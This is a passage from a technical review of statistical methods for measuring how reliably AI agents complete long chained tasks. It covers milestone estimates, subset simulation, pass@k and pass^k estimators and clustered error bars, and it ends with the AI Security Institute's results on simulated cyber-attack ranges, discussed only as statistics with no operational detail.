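| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of estimate | Strict grading | Outcome grading |
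|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifying a program twice | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Marathon pace calculation | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Freon volume calculation | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Food sales analysis | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Repeated doubling | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 44.4% | | 46.1% | 58.2% |

With strict grading, the measured success rate fell outside the milestone estimate's confidence interval for only one task, the program modification. With outcome grading, it fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the estimate was too low for every task.

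The single miss under strict grading is weak evidence against the method, because the measured rate of 1% comes from one success in 100 runs. An agent with a true rate of 0.1% would succeed at least once in about 10% of such experiments. Two of the seven misses under outcome grading were by less than two percentage points, which is within the error of the measured rates, but chance is unlikely to explain the gaps of 40 points in the scavenger hunt and 35 points in the freon task. Nine of the ten tasks had strict success rates of at least 20%, so the experiment gives little direct evidence of how large the method's error is when success is rare.

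### Other routes to the goal

The estimates were too low because agents often reached the right answer without passing every milestone in order. In the scavenger hunt, only 46 of the 79 runs with a correct final answer had done so. The full success rate is a sum:

P(success) = P(success through every milestone in order) + P(success in any other way)

The milestone method estimates only the first term. For example, the trip agent might buy a combined flight and hotel package and never reach the separate hotel milestone. If it completes the trip this way in 1% of runs, its true success rate is 1.1%, but the milestone estimate stays at 0.1%. More attempts would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

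Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as tasks become more complex. A programmer debugging a large codebase can start with any of several bugs, so a fixed order of milestones excludes many good solutions. Evaluators can use only milestones that every successful run must pass, but the method may then save little effort. If signing in is the only such milestone for the trip agent, the remaining stage has a pass rate of 0.002, which is nearly as hard to measure as the pass rate for the whole task.

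Apparent mistakes also don't reliably show whether a run can still succeed. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted coding agents from intermediate states of their own failed runs and measured the chance of success from each state. They also asked language models to mark the step where each run first went wrong. For 66% of these labels, the chance of success did not drop at the marked step. The agent may still have been able to recover in some of these cases, and may already have had little chance in others. An evaluator who ended each run at the first apparent mistake would miss any later recovery.

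### Starting from a supplied state

Phuong and colleagues started the later stages from a human-written solution to the earlier ones, which is often cleaner than anything the agent would have produced. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports that failures left in an agent's history lower its chance of success from that point on, much as planted errors did in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task. Starting from a clean history can therefore make the estimate too high. If it raises each of the trip agent's last three pass rates by half, the estimate rises from 0.10% to 0.34%.

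The estimate for the program modification task depended heavily on the starting state. Only seven of the 100 attempts passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions, and continuing from these led to the estimate of 0.1%. When the researchers started the second stage from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%. One success in 100 complete runs is too little evidence to show which estimate was closer to the true success rate.

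A supplied state can also make the estimate too low, by removing an advantage that the agent had gained earlier in the run. Suppose that in 10% of runs the agent works out how the travel site functions and passes each of the four milestones with probability 0.5. In the other runs it passes each with probability 0.05. It then completes

0.1 × 0.5⁴ + 0.9 × 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.63%

of runs, nearly all of them runs in which it understood the site. If each stage starts with a fresh history, the agent has to work out the site again every time. Its average pass rate is then 0.095 at each milestone, and the product is 0.095⁴ ≈ 0.008%, almost 80 times too low.

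A milestone estimate based on supplied states can be biased upward or downward, so it is not a reliable lower or upper bound on the agent's success rate.

### Expert best-of-N

For milestones that the agent never passes, Phuong and colleagues proposed a method called expert best-of-N. At each step, the model generates N possible responses, and software sorts them by the probability the model gives them. A human expert chooses the first one that seems to make progress. If this is number i on the list, the step receives a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), and the product of all the weights is the estimated success rate.

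The weight is 1/2 for the first response and 1/6 for the second, so it never exceeds 1/2, even if every response would have worked. Over twenty steps, the estimated success rate is therefore at most (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million, even for an agent that never fails. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, the method gave an estimate of 0.4% for the repeated doubling task, which the agent solved in 96% of runs, and 0.2% for the freon task, which it solved in 91%.

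The correct weight comes from importance sampling, a technique that makes an event more common and then compensates by weighting each result by its original probability divided by its probability under the altered procedure. Suppose that nine out of ten responses make progress and the expert always picks one of these at random. Each useful response is then 1/0.9 times as likely as before, so its weight should be 0.9.

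### Subset simulation

Højmark and colleagues point out that the milestone method resembles subset simulation, which engineers use to estimate how likely a structure is to fail. Subset simulation breaks a rare failure into a series of nested events, F₁ to F_L, each contained in the one before:

P(F_L) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_L | F_(L−1))

For a bridge, the events could be that the deck bends by more than 10 centimetres, more than 20, and so on up to the point of failure. The engineer:

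1. simulates the bridge under many random loads and records how far the deck bends,
2. sets the first threshold at the level that a tenth of the simulations exceed,
3. makes small random changes to the loads in that tenth, accepting only changes that keep the deck above the threshold,
4. uses these new cases to set the next threshold, and continues until the threshold reaches the point of failure.

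Each threshold multiplies the probability by 0.1, so estimating a failure probability of one in 100,000 takes about five rounds. At 20,000 simulations per round, that is about 100,000 simulations, compared with the 10 million that Wang and colleagues give for direct sampling.

#### Resampling an agent's own states

An agent's run has no obvious equivalent of a slightly different load. Instead, the evaluator can save the state of every run that passes a milestone, draw from the saved states at random, and continue each copy with fresh randomness. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes this technique, known as splitting, for simulated networks. Splitting works only if the simulator can resume from an intermediate state. For the trip agent, the saved state would have to include the conversation, the browser, the travel site's records and the number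 of actions left.

Resampling removes the bias from supplied states, because each stage starts from the mixture of good and bad states that the agent produces. In the example where the agent understands the site in 10% of runs, the results would on average be:

| Milestone | Share of starting states in which the agent understands the site | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in | 10% | 0.095 |
| Flight booked | 53% | 0.287 |
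| Hotel booked | 92% | 0.463 |
| Itinerary filed | 99% | 0.496 |

The product is 0.63%, which equals the true success rate. The estimate works only if each copy keeps the conversation in which the agent learned about the site.

When attempts start from only a few successful states, the estimate can be much less precise than the number of attempts suggests. In the program modification task, 100 attempts at the second milestone started from seven states. If attempts from the same state have a correlation of 0.3, those 100 attempts give about as much precision as 20 independent ones. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) notes that subset simulation also produces dependent samples.

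Resampling cannot recover routes that bypass a milestone, because the evaluator discards those runs. Subset simulation can also lose routes. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) explain in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* that if a system can fail in several distinct ways, the samples may become trapped around one of them and give a wrong estimate.

### Rare-event methods for language models

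An evaluator could score overall progress instead of using fixed milestones, to avoid ruling out unusual routes. The ideal score is the chance of eventual success from the current state. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that at the start of a run, this chance is the probability the evaluator wants to know. Training a model to predict it is also hard, because the training data would contain very few successes.

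Yang and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They alter the language model's parameters to make the rare event more common, generate text with the altered model, and weight each result by the ratio of the two models' probabilities. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma 2 model with 2.6 billion parameters, for events as rare as one in a billion. In tests where the event was the presence of particular tokens in the text, with a probability between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after accounting for training. The estimates were still rough, and for GPT-2 and events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of them were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

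Long agent runs would be harder, because a run's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If the two models' probabilities typically differ by 10% per token and these differences are independent, the weight of a 1,000-token run typically varies by a factor of about 24 in either direction. A few runs with very large weights could dominate the estimate.

Other researchers have adapted methods closer to subset simulation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses splitting with thresholds set from the observed scores. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) searches through prompts while raising a threshold for the severity of the model's response. Wang and colleagues score an input by how close it is to known failures in a model's internal representation, so nobody has to design the score by hand.

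These methods estimate how often a language model gives a rare kind of response, not how often an agent completes a long task. Højmark and colleagues came closer to the second problem by resampling runs, but the lowest success rate they measured directly was about 1%.

### Risk models built as products

Researchers also multiply stage probabilities to estimate the risk of harm in the real world, usually with expert judgements in place of measured pass rates. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyber attacks in which the attackers use AI. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The probability of success is itself a product over n stages:

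P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Here sᵢ means that stage i succeeds, and B is the AI system's benchmark score. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for one model, and a language model simulating experts estimated them for the others. The researchers advise against using the resulting figures for decisions yet.

#### Correlation between stages

Each factor depends on the previous stage and on the benchmark score, so the stages need not be independent. If an attack ends at the first failure, success at one stage implies success at all earlier ones, and the formula is exact. But the experts must then estimate each stage's success rate among attempts that passed every earlier stage.

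Experts can easily misjudge the success rate among attempts that reach a given stage, because this rate rises as attempts against harder targets drop out. Suppose that each stage succeeds with probability 0.9 against half of all targets and 0.3 against the other half, which are better defended. The rate is then 0.60 at the first stage, 0.75 at the second and almost 0.90 at the tenth, and all ten stages succeed in 17% of attempts. An expert who gives 0.75 for every stage after the first would estimate that only 0.60 × 0.75⁹ ≈ 4.5% of attempts complete all ten.

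The benchmark score accounts for only one shared cause, the capability of the AI system. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), describes two ways to represent others. A modeller can add a common cause, such as the attacker's skill, that influences several stages. If the cause is unknown, the modeller can represent the correlation directly with a copula, a function that links separate probability distributions. The researchers left copulas out of the cyber models for simplicity.

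Each simulation draws all its factors from one expert to account for correlation between that expert's estimates, so an optimist's high estimates are multiplied together. Averaging the experts' estimates before multiplying would lower the result, just as averaging step rates over easy and hard tasks did. Sampling one expert at a time preserves the experts' disagreement about the rates, but it does not represent dependence between the stages of an actual attack.

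#### Alternative routes and repeated attempts

When an attacker can try either of two techniques, the cyber models treat the techniques as independent. If each works half the time, the chance that at least one works is 75% under this assumption, but only 50% if they always succeed or fail together. Ignoring positive correlation therefore overestimates the probability of success when either technique is enough, and underestimates it when both are necessary.

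The models also share the milestone method's problem with missing routes. Modellers can add a "leak" term for unlisted routes, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. Stages are strictly pass or fail, so the models cannot represent how a partly successful stage affects the next one.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that attackers learn from failure, so a model that treats repeated attempts as independent underestimates their chance of eventual success. Lasting differences between targets lower that chance relative to the model's estimate, just as such differences between travel sites lowered the chance that at least one of two runs succeeded.

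#### Limits without assumptions about dependence

A modeller can calculate the range of results that the known rates allow instead of assuming independence. If the trip agent's rates of 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 came from unrelated tests of each step, the chance that all four steps pass in one run could be anywhere from 0 to 0.10. The upper limit is 100 times the product of the four rates, which is 0.001.

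*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) uses limits of this kind to assess the risk of violations by AI agents. Simulations that assumed independence underestimated the worst-case risk when the correlations were unknown, but overestimated the risk and raised too many false alarms when the inputs were positively correlated.

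## Scores, repeated runs and error bars

A step's pass rate depends on how the grader treats the steps after a mistake. Suppose the trip agent must also order an airport taxi, and one run goes as follows:

1. It signs in.
2. It books a flight for Wednesday instead of Tuesday.
3. It books a hotel from Wednesday.
4. It orders a taxi to meet the Wednesday flight.
5. It files an itinerary with the confirmation numbers of these bookings.

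Only step 2 contains a new mistake, but the traveller still misses the Tuesday meeting.

### Three ways to mark the steps

| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | Pass | Fail | Unmarked | Unmarked | Unmarked |
| Carry the error forward | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Restart from a correct state | Pass | Fail | New attempt | New attempt | New attempt |

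A grader who stops at the first error measures how often each step passes when all earlier steps have passed. By the chain rule of probability, the product of these rates is the chance of an error-free run. But fewer runs reach the later steps, so there is less evidence about them. If every rate is 80%, only 41% of runs reach step 5.

Mathematics examiners often carry an error forward, so a pupil who correctly uses a wrong earlier result loses marks only once. For an agent, this method measures how often it handles a step correctly given its own earlier results, right or wrong. Sinha and colleagues scored individual turns of their running-sum task this way. With this method, every run provides evidence about all five steps, but the grader needs a rule that relates each answer to its input. A stored answer such as "hotel from Tuesday" would mark step 3 wrong even if the agent had correctly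 used a wrong earlier result. A wrong input can also change how hard a step is. If the agent books a return flight for the same day, there is no hotel night to book.

In the third method, the tester supplies a correct flight booking and lets the agent attempt step 3 from there. This gives the pass rate for step 3 with correct inputs, whether or not the agent would have produced them. Like milestone estimates, this rate can be higher or lower than the rate after an error-free start.

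Suppose the agent books the right flight in 80% of runs. It books a matching hotel 90% of the time after booking the right flight, 60% of the time after booking a wrong one, and 95% of the time when it starts afresh with a supplied flight.

| Method | Hotel pass rate | Multiplied by the flight rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Carry the error forward | 0.84 | 0.67 |
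| Restart from a correct state | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The agent gets both bookings right in 72% of runs, so only the first method predicts the chain correctly here. The other two are more useful for finding which steps the agent is bad at, since an early failure doesn't hide the later steps.

### Final outcomes and partial credit

A grader can also ignore the steps and check only whether the traveller has the right trip. The example run then scores zero. This method measures how often users get what they asked for, and it accepts any route to the goal, including those that milestone estimates miss. But an agent that fails at sign-in gets the same score as one that fails at the last step. On very hard chains, nearly all agents score zero, so the evaluator cannot compare them.

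Weighted partial credit separates such agents. Khanal and colleagues give each subtask a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and score a run as

score = sum of wᵢ over the subtasks completed correctly

In a task to fix slow database queries, finding the cause earns 0.25, a fix that reduces the number of queries earns 0.35, keeping the data intact earns 0.20 and passing the tests earns 0.20. The weights are a matter of judgement, and the grader still has to decide how to treat steps after an error. If the five steps of the trip have weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the example run scores 0.7 if later steps get credit for being consistent with the error, and 0.1 if a step gets credit only when it is right for the Tuesday trip.

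Agents with the same average partial credit can have different success rates. An average of 0.8 could come from an agent that completes 80% of its runs and achieves nothing in the rest, or from one that always leaves out the last fifth of the work.

Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHorizon*, measured both quantities on 1,050 business tasks in which later activities use the results of earlier ones. They graded task size by the amount of text that a successful reference run exchanged with its tools, from 64,000 to a million tokens. Between the smallest and largest tasks, the average share of local goals that five models completed fell from 90.4% to 46.8%. The share of tasks they completed in full fell further, from 75.5% to 22.3%. On the largest tasks, the results were:

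| Model | Local goals completed | Whole tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 73.4% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56.1% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 48.9% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.1% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21.3% | 8.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranks above Gemini 3.8 Flash on partial credit but below it on whole tasks. In the finance environment, GPT-5.6 Sol met 85.8% of the local goals in the largest tasks but completed none of those tasks in full. A company that needs finished accounts would learn little from the 85.8% figure. But partial credit helps explain failures, because it can help show that an agent stopped early, which final outcomes alone would not. On the largest tasks, 54% of the unsuccessful final answers came from runs that had met less than a quarter of their goals and still had over half of their tool calls left.

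### pass@k and pass^k

If an agent passes a task with probability p and its runs are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark's pass@k and pass^k are averages of these values over its tasks. The average success rate does not determine either of them:

| Success rates on the tasks | Average | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 50% | 97% | 3% |
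| 80% on half, 20% on the other half | 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 100% on half, 0% on the other half | 50% | 50% | 50% |

For two runs, pass^2 is the average of p² across tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. This equals p̄² + σ², where p̄ is the mean of p and σ² is its variance across tasks. Variation in success rates between tasks therefore raises pass^2 by σ² and lowers pass@2 by the same amount. For any k, pass^k lies between p̄^k, when all tasks are equally hard for the agent, and p̄, when it always passes some tasks and always fails the rest.

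Khanal and colleagues cite an early result from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that introduced pass^k, the rate of success in all k runs of a task. GPT-4o passed 61% of retail tasks in a single run but only 25% in all eight runs. If the tasks had all been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2% (0.61⁸). Researchers at Princeton report a substantial gap between pass@k, the rate of at least one success in k runs, and pass^k for every model they tested. Some gap is unavoidable unless an agent always passes or always fails each task, so evaluators should look at its size. In APIFlow-Bench, for example, models with similar pass@5 differed widely in pass^5.

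#### Estimating them from a limited number of runs

Suppose an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task. The obvious estimate of pass^k is (c/n)^k. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proves that for k above 1 this estimate is too high on average, and that the corresponding estimate of pass@k is too low. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* explains that these biases arise because the obvious estimate is equivalent to drawing k of the recorded runs with replacement, so one success can count several times.

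The unbiased estimates use groups of k different runs:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the first formula is the share of groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Each group has probability p^k of being all successes, so the share is correct on average. With six successes in eight runs, 20 of the 56 groups of three are all successes, and the estimate of pass^3 is 0.36. Raising the observed success rate to the power k instead gives 0.75³ ≈ 0.42. The difference is larger when k is close to n. For a task with p = 0.5 and five runs, the true pass^5 is 3%, while the second method gives 11% on average.

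The unbiased formulas need at least k runs of every task. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased formula for pass@k can use fewer. With n runs, unbiased estimates exist only for polynomials in p of degree n or lower, and (1 − p)^k has degree k. The same argument applies to p^k.

Some evaluators prefer the biased version of pass^k. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses it for 507 business tasks with 20 runs each, because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes. At k = 20, a task with 19 successes contributes 0 to the unbiased average and 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 to the biased one. The unbiased estimate is correct on average over many tasks, but the zeros make it almost useless for a single hard task. Choosing k well below the number of runs reduces both the bias in one version and the number of zeros in the other.

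#### Four successes in four runs

*The reliability gap* (Merlet Echavarría, 2026) applies pass^4 by comparing METR's single-run and four-run horizons. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites average ratios of single-run to four-run horizon from that paper: 2.33 for version 1.0 of METR's suite and 2.39 for version 1.1. At such a ratio, an agent with a 12-hour single-run horizon would succeed in all four runs on half of the tasks that take people about five hours.

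This loss is much smaller than it would be if all tasks of the same length were equally hard for an agent. The agent would then have a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs only at the length where a single run succeeds 84% of the time. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.8, that is one eighth of the 50% horizon. If the agent always passed some tasks and always failed the rest, the two horizons would be equal. The observed factor lies between these cases, as we would expect from the high agreement between runs that Nguyen and Fithian found.

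### The *Beyond pass@1* framework

Khanal and colleagues published their framework in April 2026 to measure how reliability changes with task length. They wrote 33 tasks for each combination of three kinds of work (software, web research and document processing) and four ranges of human time. Ten open models attempted every task three times with a standard agent loop and three times with an added notepad, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. With the standard loop, average single-run success was:

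| Human time | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| Over 2 hours | 52.1% |

The framework defines a reliability decay curve as pass^k plotted against task length. But the main results use single-run success and partial credit, so they do not show how often all three runs of a task succeeded.

Some models that scored similarly on short tasks scored very differently on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B passed 74.7% of the shortest tasks and 54.5% of the longest, while Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% and 34.3%. The notepad didn't help any model on the longer tasks. It lowered partial credit by 0.14 for Kimi K2.5, 0.13 for Mistral 24B, and 0.08 or less for the others.

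Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster with task length than it would if steps were independent. For Qwen3 30B, they raise 0.758 to the power 4 to predict 33% success on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, but the model achieved 22.2%. The power of 4 assumes that these tasks are four times as long as the shortest ones. If length is measured by human time, a ratio of 15 is at least as plausible, and the prediction becomes less than 2%, far below the actual rate. They attribute the fast decline to positively correlated errors. However, if each step's success rate is fixed, a shared cause that makes steps pass or fail together raises the chance that all of them pass, as in the coin-toss example.

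#### Variance and meltdowns

The framework also includes the variance amplification factor, the variance of success across longer tasks divided by the variance across shorter ones. The four strongest models had factors of 2.37 or more, and the other six had 1.26 or less. Khanal and colleagues call high values a sign of capability and recommend models that have both a high factor and high success on long tasks.

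The average success rates nearly determine these values. If an agent passes most tasks either always or never, the variance across tasks is close to p(1 − p), where p is now the average success rate. Dividing this quantity for the longer tasks by the same quantity for the shorter ones gives the last column:

| Model | Shorter tasks | Longer tasks | Reported factor | Factor from p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
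| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The factor therefore adds little information beyond the success rates and is a poor basis for choosing a model. An agent that passed 99% of both groups would have a factor of about 1.

The framework also includes a test for meltdowns, in which an agent stops making coherent progress. It measures the entropy of each group of five consecutive tool calls, which is highest when every call uses a different tool. On the longest tasks, the test detected meltdowns in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, although these two models had the highest partial credit. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies. A simpler explanation is that five calls exceed the entropy threshold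 only if they use at least four different tools, which can be a normal part of complex work. An agent that keeps repeating one call has an entropy of zero, so the test misses that kind of meltdown.

### Effective sample size

The formula for the effective number of related language models also applies to step results from the same chain. To derive it, suppose that a benchmark has N results in clusters of m, such as chains of m steps. Each result has variance v, and any two in the same cluster have correlation r. The sum of one cluster has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so its variance is

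mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv(1 + (m − 1)r)

Adding up the N/m clusters and dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

v(1 + (m − 1)r) / N

For independent results, it would be v/N. The N results are therefore worth

N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. A hundred step results from ten chains of ten steps, with a correlation of 0.3, are worth 100/3.7 ≈ 27. If 80% of the steps pass, the standard error is 7.7 percentage points instead of 4. Making the ten chains longer at the same correlation could never raise their worth above 10/0.3 ≈ 33 results.

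A correlation of 0.3 is not extreme for a chain, since the flight and hotel results in the first shared-cause example had a correlation of 0.375. Results from neighbouring steps are often more correlated than those from distant steps, in which case r is the average correlation over all pairs of steps in a chain.

### Standard errors by chain or environment

An evaluator can get a correct standard error without estimating r. If the clusters are the same size, the standard error is the standard deviation of the clusters' average scores divided by the square root of the number of clusters.

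Suppose the trip agent makes 50 runs on each of five travel sites and succeeds in 90%, 80%, 70%, 50% and 10% of them. The average is 60%, and the standard deviation of the five rates is 0.316. The standard error is 0.316/√5 ≈ 0.14, compared with 0.03 if all 250 runs were independent. With only five sites, a 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, so it extends from about 21% to 99%.

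For quantities without a simple formula, such as a time horizon or an average pass^k, the evaluator can resample whole environments and recalculate the score each time, as Wan and colleagues did with the worlds of APIFlow-Bench. The interval is the middle 95% of the recalculated scores. This bootstrap interval is usually too narrow when there are few environments. For the five travel sites, the bootstrap standard error would be about 11% below the one from the formula. If an agent succeeds in every run, every resample gives the same score and the interval has zero width, even though the agent could still fail on a new site.

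The right cluster depends on where the evaluator wants the result to apply. The evaluator should resample sites to predict performance on new travel sites, but keep the sites fixed and resample trips within them to predict performance on new trips through the same five sites. METR's suite has about 230 tasks from about 80 families, and models typically attempt each task eight times. Each model therefore makes about 1,800 runs, but a conclusion about new kinds of task is based on only about 80 clusters. Khanal and colleagues ran each model about 300 times on 99 tasks in each range of task length. The intervals they report for each range are about as wide as 99 independent results, one per task, would give.

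Comparisons between agents can be much more precise than their individual scores. Suppose a second agent succeeds in 95%, 85%, 85%, 60% and 25% of its runs on the same five sites, beating the first by 5, 5, 15, 10 and 15 points. The average difference is 10 points, with a standard error of only 2.2 because both agents do worse on the same sites and subtraction removes that shared difficulty. An evaluator who checked only whether the two agents' intervals overlapped would miss a fairly clear difference.

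### New chains or more runs

Extra runs remove only the part of the error that comes from luck in single runs. With E environments, C chains in each and R runs of each chain, the variance of the average score is

σ²(environment)/E + σ²(chain)/(EC) + σ²(run)/(ECR)

The number of runs R appears only in the last term. Suppose that the three variances are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10, and that the benchmark has ten environments with three chains each and five runs per chain. The evaluator can afford to double the 150 runs:

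| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 150 | 0.095 |
| Twice as many runs per chain | 300 | 0.093 |
| Twice as many chains per environment | 300 | 0.084 |
| Twice as many environments | 300 | 0.067 |

More runs on the original chains cannot lower the standard error below 0.091. Testlet effects limit the precision of ability estimates in a similar way. Repeated runs are still necessary to estimate pass^k and to distinguish chance failures from persistent weaknesses, but a handful per chain is often enough for the average score.

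When METR (2026) enlarged its suite for version 1.1, it more than doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times. Adding tasks requires more than computing time, however. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks.

### What to record and publish

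Published averages rarely contain enough detail to change the scoring rule or correct the error bars afterwards. Technical faults can distort them too. In a trial of Khanal and colleagues' benchmark, three free models used up their daily quotas after the short tasks and before the long ones, which inflated their apparent success by up to 15%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts such faults as failures, which answers a different question from leaving them out. A benchmark of chained tasks should publish:

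- the result of every step in every run, with the input the step received and a mark for steps the agent never reached,
- whether the run was still correct at checkpoints set in advance, which also allows tests of the prefix assumption,
- the final outcome and the reason the run ended, including technical faults,
- the number of runs and successes for each task, so that readers can calculate pass@k and pass^k,
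- labels for the chain, the environment and the batch in which each run started,
- the version of the model and its software, with limits on time and tool calls,
- the scoring rule, the weights for partial credit and the cluster used for the error bars.

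## Decisions at capability and reliability thresholds

Evaluators use scores on chained tasks to decide whether an agent has a dangerous capability and whether it is dependable enough to use. An agent crosses a danger threshold if it can succeed at least once in the number of attempts an attacker would make, so the relevant score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If one in ten attempts to take over a company's network succeeds, the attacker may lose only some computing time on the other nine. An agent crosses a dependability threshold only if nearly all its attempts succeed, because each failure harms the user. A travel company could not use an agent that books one trip in ten correctly. The relevant score for dependability is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed.

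One genuine success proves that an agent can complete a task, but a few failures are weak evidence that it can't. An agent with a 26% success rate has a 5% chance of failing ten runs in a row. Ten successes in a row are equally weak evidence of dependability, because an agent with a 74% success rate has a 5% chance of producing them. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 99%, an evaluator needs about 300 independent runs without a failure.

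### Ten steps and ten attempts

Suppose an attack has ten steps and an agent passes each step 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, the agent completes 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of its runs. If a shared cause makes all the steps of a run pass or fail together, the agent completes 80%.

When the agent attacks the same target ten times, its chance of succeeding at least once depends on whether the attempts are independent. If they are, and each succeeds with probability 10.7%, the chance is 1 − 0.893¹⁰ ≈ 68%. If the agent instead always succeeds on the same 10.7% of targets and never on the others, the success rate stays at 10.7% after ten attempts.

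| Steps of a run | Attempts on one target | One attempt succeeds | At least one of ten succeeds | All ten succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 11% | 68% | About 0% |
| Independent | Always the same result | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Pass or fail together | Independent | 80% | Almost 100% | 11% |
| Pass or fail together | Always the same result | 80% | 80% | 80% |

An evaluator who assumes that both steps and attempts are independent predicts a 68% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. That is too low if only the steps are dependent and too high if only the attempts are. If both are dependent, the prediction is fairly close to the true 80%, but only because the errors partly cancel. Both assumptions lead the evaluator to underestimate dependability. The predicted chance of ten successes in a row is about two in ten billion, while the true chance is 11% if only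 the steps or only the attempts are dependent, and 80% if both are.

### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether AI models can carry out cyber attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, the main test was a range called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from exploring a corporate network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, doing so in 3 of 10 runs and completing 22 steps on average.

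The average of 22/32, or 69%, counts every step that a run never reached as a failure, so one early failure is counted many times. An evaluator who knew only this average might mistake it for the pass rate of independent steps and predict a completion rate of 0.6875³² ≈ 0.000006, about six in a million.

A better calculation assumes that the agent has the same chance q of passing each step it reaches. The expected number of completed steps is then

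q + q² + … + q³²

which equals 22 when q is about 0.976. The predicted completion rate is 0.976³² ≈ 46%. AISI published neither prediction. Both are simple calculations from its average, and they assume that the agent has to complete the steps in order. AISI describes its ranges as sequential attack chains, which supports this assumption, but an agent that finds a way around some steps would violate it.

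The predicted 46% is compatible with the observed 3 of 10, since an agent with that completion rate would finish three or fewer of ten runs about a quarter of the time. But the prediction assumes a constant chance of continuing. The same average could come from any completion rate between 0%, if every run stops after step 22, and 69%, if the agent completes every step in 69% of runs and none in the rest.

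The published figures hint that unfinished runs ended later than a constant chance of continuing would predict. Three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps each. With a constant chance of continuing, they would average between 13 and 14. A single hard step after about 18 steps, which the agent passes 30% of the time, would reproduce both the average and the completion rate. Claude Opus 4.6 shows a similar pattern. It averaged 16 steps, which would imply a 22% completion rate under the constant-chance model, but it finished none of its ten runs. Both differences could be due to chance.

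Some unfinished runs may not have failed at any step. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was making progress up to that limit. In survival analysis, such a run is censored, meaning it ended before anyone could see whether it would fail.

#### Later results on the ranges

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. The earlier version had become stuck in the range's office network, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

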